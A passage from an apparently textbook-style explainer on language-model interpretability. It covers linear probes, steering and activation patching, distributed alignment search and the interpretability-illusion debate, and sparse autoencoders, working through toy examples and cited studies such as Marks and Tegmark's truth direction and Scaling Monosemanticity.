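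A successful linear probe shows that some linear function of the activations at the probed location predicts the feature on inputs like those used to test the probe.

### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe may fail because it had the wrong labels, as in Othello-GPT, too few examples, or a poor fitting procedure. On 12 classification datasets, a linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a logistic regression baseline from earlier work reached 0.944. The paper attributes the difference to training settings that suited probes with many more parameters.

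With plenty of data and a careful fit, a poor score counts strongly against a linear representation of that exact feature at that location, because the logistic regression loss has no false minima where the fit could get stuck. The information may still be present, since a nonlinear probe may recover it. The feature may also be linearly readable at another layer or token, or after a small change of labels, such as replacing "black" with "mine".

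## Evidence from interventions: adding, removing and swapping a direction

A probe can detect French from the activations at some location even if the rest of the model doesn't use that information, so researchers test whether it is used by intervening. They change the activation while the model runs, let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. If adding the French direction makes the model continue an English text in French, some later part of the model responds to that direction.

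An intervention that has no effect supports a weaker conclusion than one that does. The model may also represent the feature elsewhere, and McGrath and co-authors found in 2023 that when an intervention disables some components, others that normally do little can take over.

### Three operations

As before, steering turns an activation $h$ into $h' = h + \alpha v$, and directional ablation turns it into $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$, where $u$ is a unit vector. Swapping uses two inputs, A and B, and gives B's activation the reading that A's activation has at the same location:

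$$h_B' = h_B + (u \cdot h_A - u \cdot h_B)\,u$$

In the toy model, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ is the French direction. Suppose a French text has the activation $(7, 1)$, with a reading of 5 along $u$, and an English text has the activation $(2, 1)$, with a reading of 2. Swapping the French reading into the English text gives $(2, 1) + 3u = (3.8, 3.4)$. The reading is now 5, and the part of the activation perpendicular to $u$ is unchanged. Many papers call this swap activation patching or an interchange intervention, and use the same names for replacing the whole activation.

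Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the component, and steering tests whether increasing the component is enough to change the output. Swapping tests whether a property's effect on the output passes through the component, and works best on two inputs that differ only in that property. Swapping also sets the reading to a value that a real text produced, whereas a large steering coefficient can push it far outside the normal range.

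The length of $v$ matters for steering, since adding a vector twice as long has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$. It doesn't matter for removing or swapping the component along a line, provided that the formula corrects for length:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Doubling $v$ multiplies both $(v \cdot h)\,v$ and $v \cdot v$ by four, so dividing the first by the second gives the same result. Without the division, "removing" $v = (3, 4)$ from $(7, 1)$ would give $(7, 1) - 25\,(3, 4) = (-68, -99)$. Yao and colleagues note that researchers sometimes take one difference in means, add it at its original length in one experiment, project out its line in another, and report both as evidence for a single direction. Both experiments are valid, but the ablation supports a claim only about the line, while the steering also depends on the vector's sign and length.

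### The location of an intervention

A vector added at one token position stays in the residual stream there and can affect later positions through attention, but not earlier ones. Steering studies differ in which positions they change. Turner and co-authors, who introduced the method as "activation addition", added their vector at the start of the text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds its vector at every position after the prompt. If that works, it shows that adding the same vector at each of those positions changes what the model writes, but not that the model normally stores the feature at all of them.

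Ablating a direction at a single location removes only what earlier layers have written there. Later layers can write the feature again, and attention can copy it from other positions. Ablating the direction at every layer and position prevents both. If the output changes, it depends on the direction somewhere in the network, but the result doesn't show where. This method relies on the assumption that the same direction represents the feature throughout the network.

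Swapping at one location gives the most specific result. Researchers can repeat the swap at each layer and position to map where the difference between two inputs affects the output.

### The truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, combined such a map with probes and steering to study how Llama-2 models represent whether a statement is true. They wrote simple statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y". For other datasets, they negated these statements with "not", replaced "larger" with "smaller", or joined two city statements with "and" or "or". To test the probes on more varied text, they added three collections of 1,200 to 31,960 statements each from earlier work.

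Truth is hard to separate from probability because models assign higher probability to most true statements. The correlation between truth and the 70-billion-parameter model's assigned probability was 0.95 for the Spanish statements but $-0.89$ for their negations. Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset of 10,000 texts that state no facts. Each ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, as ranked by an earlier LLaMA model.

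To find where the models represent truth, Marks and Tegmark used a prompt with two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the 13-billion-parameter model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied whole residual-stream activations from that run into the Chicago run, one location at a time. Copying made "TRUE" more likely relative to "FALSE" at three groups of locations. The first was at the city's name and probably represents the city. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. They looked for the representation of truth in this third group, and trained the 13-billion-parameter model's probes on activations from layer 15 at the full stop.

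Logistic regression and the difference in means between true and false statements both produced probes that transferred well in the two larger models. For instance, with either method, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified the Spanish statements with more than 95% accuracy.

The steering experiment used only Spanish statements, which were in none of the training sets. Marks and Tegmark added each vector to the activations in the third group to make false statements look true, and subtracted it to make true statements look false. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement produced the same score on its own probe as the average true statement. The table shows how far each intervention moved the model's answers, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones,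 or the reverse.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
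| Larger than | logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

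In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means had a much larger effect than logistic regression in every comparison, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model the gap was smaller, and logistic regression was sometimes better at making the model treat true statements as false.

Marks and Tegmark attribute the gap to the difference between reading a feature and representing it. Logistic regression tilts its vector away from other features that overlap with truth, as in the earlier example of French and formality. The difference in means stays close to the representation vector if those features vary equally among true and false statements. They use the uncorrected difference in means for steering and for testing probes on other datasets. They correct it with the inverse of the covariance matrix only when they test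 a probe on held-out statements from its training dataset.

The toy model shows how the tilt can weaken steering. French has the representation vector $(3, 4)$, and regression finds a probe vector along $(0, 1)$. Scaled as in the experiment, the vector to add is $(0, 4)$, because it changes the probe's output by the same amount as $(3, 4)$. If a later layer reads French along $(0.6, 0.8)$, adding $(3, 4)$ raises its reading by 5, but adding $(0, 4)$ raises it by only 3.2. If the later layer instead read French along $(0, 1)$, adding either vector would raise its reading by 4. The results therefore suggest that later layers of the 13-billion-parameter model don't read truth along the direction that logistic regression finds.

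The last two rows of the table make the results harder to interpret. A difference in means between likely and unlikely text that contains no factual claims moved the smaller model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true Spanish statements are also probable. That correlation affects the other rows too, since all the steering results come from those statements. The probes are better evidence that the direction doesn't just represent probability, because probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are improbable. Steering the model on negated statements would have tested this directly. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the study also can't separate truth from common belief, because all its statements are uncontroversial.

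A model may learn to represent truth partly because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later tokens. They report a similar pattern in pretrained models, so a truth direction may partly represent what kind of text is likely to follow.

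### Steering behaviour

Most steering research aims to change how a model behaves rather than how it labels a statement. Rimsky and colleagues start with hundreds of questions, each with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. They append each answer in turn and save the residual-stream activation at the answer token, usually "A" or "B". The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations. Turner and co-authors had used a single pair of prompts, but a larger set averages out differences unrelated to the behaviour.

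Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this method on 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits and opinions. They tried every layer on validation data, and the best one was nearly the same for many datasets, so they used layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They added the vector only at the last token position, multiplied by one of seven strengths from $-1.5$ to $1.5$. Because they kept the vector's original length, a strength of 1 adds the average difference in activations between the two answers.

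Persona vectors, from 2025, extend this approach to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that produces two groups of activations from only a plain-language description of a trait. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' means. Subtracting a multiple of the vector suppresses the trait, which could counteract unwanted character changes from fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). Later work extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and added vectors together to control several traits at once.

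Developers can also use a persona vector for monitoring by measuring how far activations extend along it. This treats one vector as both a representation vector and a probe vector. If the trait's direction overlaps with those of other features, the vector that works best for steering will give false readings when those features are active. A good steering result therefore doesn't validate the monitor, which needs its own test on text where other traits vary.

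### Why steering fails on some inputs

Studies of steering often report its average effect, which can hide many failures. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each input separately. At each of seven steering strengths, they took the score of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the score of the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to these differences, where a positive slope means that steering worked as intended. Every dataset had some inputs that steering moved in the wrong direction, and in several datasets these made up almost half of the inputs.

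Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the answer showing the behaviour was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Steering still often worked better when the behaviour had one label rather than the other, and the better letter differed between datasets. The label's effect explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Balancing the labels had therefore not produced a vector that represented only the behaviour.

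They also tested whether a vector still worked when the prompt changed, such as when it included an added instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually kept working, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a limitation, because people often use steering to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

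The activations used to build a steering vector help predict whether it will fail. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Seven ways of phrasing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

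A small example shows how disagreement between the pairs can reverse steering. Suppose that showing the behaviour changes the activation by $(2, 0)$ for two thirds of the inputs and by $(-1, 1)$ for the rest. The average difference is $(1, \tfrac{1}{3})$. If the model reads the behaviour along $(-1, 1)$ for the second type of input, adding the average changes that reading by

$$(-1, 1) \cdot (1, \tfrac{1}{3}) = -\tfrac{2}{3}$$

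so steering has the opposite effect on a third of the inputs. The average effect over all inputs is still positive. In this linear setting it always equals the squared length of the steering vector, so it can't reveal that some inputs respond the wrong way.

Braun concludes that a straight line is often a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. In the example, though, both types of input have perfectly linear representations, and the failure comes from combining two features under one label. Tan and colleagues mention both possibilities and add that a dataset may be too small or poorly made. An unreliable steering vector is therefore evidence against a single direction for that behaviour as the dataset defines it, but not against directions in general.

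### Learning which subspace to swap

All these methods choose a direction by comparing activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, instead chooses a subspace by how swapping it affects the output. The researcher first proposes an algorithm the network might be using. DAS then rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match those the algorithm would give after the corresponding swap.

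Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes

$$h = (0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2,\;\; 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2)$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. For the inputs $(0, 1)$, $h$ is $(-0.34, 0.94)$, and for $(1, 1)$ it is $(0.60, 1.28)$. Swapping the first input's value from the second case into the first should make the output "true". Swapping the coordinate $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, which is too low. The value of $x_1$ lies along $u = (0.94, 0.34)$, and swapping along $u$ turns $(-0.34, 0.94)$ into $(0.60, 1.28)$, whose sum of 1.88 is high enough. DAS finds this 20-degree rotation by itself.

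The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Researchers have to measure it on new examples, since DAS can overfit. They also have to choose the number of dimensions to swap, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

A subspace with a perfect score may still not represent what it appears to. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace that appeared to represent the relation between the words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", with 100% accuracy. Further analysis showed that the subspace could be divided into separate representations of the two words, with none of the relation itself.

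### When a swap activates a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more serious problem. A swap can change the output as intended even if the original model doesn't use the swapped component for the task.

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 2 for French text and $-2$ for English text, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second is always 0, but later layers would switch the output to French if it rose. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. There are several ways to swap from the French activation $(2, 0)$ into the English activation $(-2, 0)$:

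| What is swapped | English activation afterwards | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| component along $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ | 0 |
| component along $(0, 1)$ | $(-2, 0)$ | 0 |
| the whole activation | $(2, 0)$ | 0 |
| component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0, 2)$ | 2 |

Swapping the component along the diagonal direction moves part of the difference between the languages from the first coordinate into the second. The output switches to French, although the model never used either coordinate to represent the language and no real text produces the activation $(0, 2)$. A method such as DAS, which optimises for an effect on the output, will tend to find this diagonal.

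MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix of an MLP maps 3,072 neurons to 768 stream coordinates, so the neuron activations can change along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion there using the "John and Mary" task, in which inhibition heads send a signal that makes a mover head avoid either the first or the second name. With DAS, they learned one direction for this signal in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

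| Swapped component | Reduction in the score gap between the names | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| residual stream, connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

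A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part that later layers can't read, and swapping the whole MLP activation had no useful effect, as in the two-dimensional example. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the mover heads' attention is most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it.

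Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test for it. Their counterexample uses a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The obvious direction for $x$ is $(0, 0, 1)$, and swapping along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives the correct output, 5. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this remainder gives only 1.8, so a direction that everyone considers faithful fails the test.

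This result depends on the length of the vector. The remainder has length 0.45, and the swap formula uses the vector twice, so the effect is multiplied by $0.45^2$, or about 0.2. Makelov and colleagues define swaps with unit vectors. With a unit vector, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes, so rescaling doesn't make the failure worse, as Wu and colleagues write it would. The illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also passes, because its connected part lies on the same line. This toy network has only one output, so it can't show whether the test works.

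Their more general objection doesn't depend on this calculation. Nothing keeps earlier layers from writing to directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also concede that rotating the toy network's coordinates gives the illusory direction the role of the faithful one. Calling a direction illusory in a real model assumes that the boundary between an MLP and the residual stream is meaningful. They defend this assumption by citing many studies in which attention heads and MLPs do different things.

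The two groups largely agree on the measurements in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They consider 4% a failure to find anything, and argue that the score gap is a misleading measure because it can shrink by half without changing any prediction. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure in the original paper, arguing that several components often share a task, so a component that reliably halves the gap matters. Wu and colleagues also used swap accuracy to trace where the signal enters the stream at the last token. Accuracy was 11% before layer 8, 48% for the output of that layer's attention, and 69% after the layer.

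The strongest evidence that the MLP direction is illusory comes from a control in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They still found a direction that changed the model's behaviour when swapped, and the effect was larger than before. A successful swap inside an MLP therefore isn't evidence that the MLP learned to represent the feature.

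## Evidence from sparse autoencoders: directions found without labels

To use a probe or a steering vector, a researcher must first choose a feature, and a wrong choice can hide a linear representation, as the labels "black" and "white" did in Othello-GPT. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no labels. It learns a long list of vectors, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. If activations are sums of a few representation vectors, the dictionary might recover those vectors.

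### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers choose one layer, run the model on a large collection of texts, and save the activation at every token position. They pool these activations and train the SAE on them one vector at a time, with no information about which text or position each came from.

Each entry in the dictionary has an encoder vector $e_i$, an offset $b_i$ and a decoder vector $d_i$. The encoder gives the entry a value, and the decoder adds up the decoder vectors in proportion to these values:

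$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

$$\hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Many papers call the entries "features". Others call them "latents", which is better here because it leaves open whether an entry corresponds to a feature of the model.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the values:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

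The penalty pushes most values to zero. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could shrink the penalty by scaling the values down and the decoder vectors up. The penalty also makes values too low. For example, if a single latent with a unit decoder vector accounts for an activation of length $a$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. TopK SAEs have no such penalty. They keep the $k$ highest values for each activation and set the rest to zero.

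An SAE's equations assume much of what one might hope to discover, so it returns a list of directions whether or not those assumptions hold. Each latent can contribute only multiples of one vector, so the SAE treats features as one-dimensional, and a feature such as days of the week on a circle needs several latents. Latent values can't be negative, so opposite ends of a scale need separate latents. Only a few latents can be active at once. Because $d_i$ is the same at every token position, if a model represented French along one vector early in a text and along another later, the SAE would need two latents, and nothing would mark them as the same feature.

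### Why encoder and decoder vectors differ

The encoder vector serves as a probe vector and the decoder vector as a representation vector. In the earlier example, the representation vectors were $(1, 0)$ for "cat" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "cheerful". Encoding along $(1, 0)$ assigns a cat value of 0.6 to a cheerful text without a cat. An offset of $-0.6$ removes this error but also lowers the value for a text with two units of cat from 2 to 1.4. The probe vector $(1, -0.75)$ avoids both errors, so it is a better encoder vector, but the decoder vector still has to be $(1, 0)$.

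Some early SAEs used the same vector to encode and decode each feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* because they expected the two vectors to be similar, because sharing one halves the memory needed, and because it leaves no doubt about which vector to interpret. They saw no loss of performance in the residual stream.

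### From Pythia-70M to Claude 3 Sonnet

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. To score a latent, they showed GPT-4 texts that activated it and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's values on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true values.

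In Pythia-70M, latents scored much higher for interpretability on average than random directions or directions from principal component analysis (PCA) or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last. The stream's own coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions, as expected if the basis is arbitrary. Many latents still scored poorly. The first five in the layer 1 dictionary had scores of 0.33, $-0.11$, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

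The researchers also tested latents by intervening on them. One latent was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. In Pythia-410M, they used latents to swap names in sentences like the "John and Mary" prompts. Swapping a few latents brought the output closer to the target than swapping the same number of PCA directions.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

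| Latents | Dead | Remaining latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

One latent in the largest dictionary had almost all of its highest values on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on images of the bridge and on descriptions of it in several other languages, although the SAE's training data contained no images. It had lower values on other bridges and tourist attractions.

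Templeton and colleagues then fixed this latent at ten times its highest recorded value while Claude answered questions, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing a latent's value from $f_i$ to $c$ adds $(c - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation, so this is steering with the latent's decoder vector. The result shows that later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits its label. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the experiment gives little evidence about how Claude uses the direction on ordinary text.

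Removing latents that are active at their natural values is a better test of that. Templeton and colleagues did this for the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", setting each active latent to zero in turn. The two that contributed most to Claude predicting "sad" rather than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

Most of these latents were not simply copies of neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

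### Dictionaries for MLP and attention outputs

A dictionary trained on the output of one MLP or attention sublayer lists only what that sublayer writes to the residual stream.

This matters when several layers write a feature together. Suppose that, for French text, the MLP in layer 5 adds $(3, 0)$ and the MLP in layer 9 adds $(0, 4)$. Separate dictionaries trained on the two outputs would find $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, but not their sum $(3, 4)$, which is the vector in the stream after layer 9. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition and chose the residual stream partly to reduce it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a dictionary trained on the stream after layer 7 would still find only $(3, 0)$. Another approach is to train dictionaries on several layers at once.

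When a sparse autoencoder is trained on attention outputs, its latents represent information that heads have gathered from the current token position and earlier ones. A feature may be spread across several heads, and also across layers.

Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on an MLP's neurons, before its second matrix, but training takes more compute because there are so many neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues tried this, many latents died. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret, except in early layers. Fewer latents died when the encoder and decoder had separate vectors. The neurons can also vary along directions that don't affect the second matrix's output, as Makelov and colleagues showed in GPT-2 small, so some latents may describe variation that never reaches the rest of the model.

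### Splitting: how many features are there?

The smallest Claude dictionary has one San Francisco latent, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. This is called feature splitting. The latents in the larger dictionaries have decoder vectors close to that of the single latent in the smallest, but they represent more specific concepts. The number of San Francisco features therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, although Claude's weights are the same in all three cases.

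Larger dictionaries also have latents for concepts that smaller ones lack. Even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude could list them all when asked. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent if its frequency in the training text was above roughly one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The reconstruction can still carry information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

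Splitting would matter less if one dictionary size or sparsity level were clearly right. Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty $\lambda$ and found a smooth trade-off between the number of active latents and the reconstruction error, without a kink that might mark a natural number of features. They regard this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

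### Absorption: latents with unexpected gaps

Templeton and colleagues checked that texts with high values for a latent matched its description, but they had more difficulty checking whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that latents can systematically fail to activate when the concept is present.

The researchers began with four features whose directions were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 did, just as "the word is *short*" is true only when "the word starts with S" is true. The SAE now learned a latent for feature 0 that switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder vector for feature 1's latent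 became the sum of both features' vectors.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the features' orthogonal unit vectors, and suppose both features are present with value 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent along $r_0 + r_1$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The latent for feature 0 then needs to be off when both features are present. Its encoder vector can be $r_0 - r_1$, which gives 1 when only feature 0 is present and 0 when both are. Its decoder vector is still $r_0$, so the encoder and decoder vectors differ even though the features are orthogonal.

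Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B on a task where the model names the first letter of a word. They used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S" and classified words with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. But this latent was inactive on "short", while a latent for that word was active. The decoder vector of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S". This was about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent's activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

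Removing the "short" latent changed the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers projected the probe's direction out of this latent, removing it no longer had a significant effect. Gemma therefore used the first-letter direction for "short" too, and the SAE had split that direction between latents because of its training penalty.

Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. The best single latents in every SAE classified first letters worse than the linear probe did. Absorption is strong evidence against treating latents as the model's own units, because it arises even when every feature is linear and sparse, as the method assumes.

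### What the dictionary leaves out

Removing the difference $h - \hat h$ can worsen the model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations after layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25 to 40, which is a loss increase of about 0.47 nats per token.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that larger SAEs reconstruct poorly mostly the same contexts that smaller ones do. This is some evidence against the idea that the error consists mainly of rare features that don't yet have a latent, because larger dictionaries should gradually remove such error. The paper also found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length.

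An SAE's error can be predictable without containing any missing features. If an SAE rebuilt every activation $h$ in the right direction but at 80% of its length, the error would be exactly $0.2h$. The half of the error that a linear function can't predict is harder to explain, and Engels and colleagues suggest that it may be fundamentally different from the rest. Choosing the latents' values with a better method reduced this half only slightly, while a linear map from the outputs of an SAE at an earlier layer reduced it more.

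### Training again with another random seed

If an SAE finds the model's own set of features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

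The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30%.

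Overlap fell with more latents or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. It also depended on the sparsity rule. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison on GPT-2, SAEs that used ReLU with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% of latents shared. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU with a sparsity penalty.

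The latents without a partner had lower interpretability scores on average, but some had clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its cosine similarity with its nearest match in the other SAE was about 0.10, no better than chance for a dictionary of this size. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

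Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reply that latents that differ between seeds (unstable latents) matter less than those that recur (stable latents). Across several models, layers and types of SAE, stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but the subspaces containing them reappeared under other seeds.

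Two SAEs can span the same space without sharing any latents. In four dimensions, for example, one SAE might use the four coordinate axes as decoder vectors, while another uses $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$, $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$. Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or $-0.5$, so no latent counts as shared. This possibility makes seed dependence less of a problem for finding which subspace a model uses, but seed dependence still counts against the claim that each latent's direction is one of the model's own units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that two dictionaries can function similarly without containing the same features.

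Dictionaries of nearly random vectors can also score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder vectors stayed frozen during training. Classifiers using five latents scored only 3 to 8% lower with the frozen versions. A version whose decoder vectors could change only slightly matched, and sometimes beat, ordinary ReLU SAEs on how well the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training has found the right directions.

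### Comparisons with probes and steering vectors

Even if latents aren't the model's own units, using them might work better for detecting or changing a feature than the simpler method of making a vector from labelled examples. The evidence depends on how many examples the simpler method uses.

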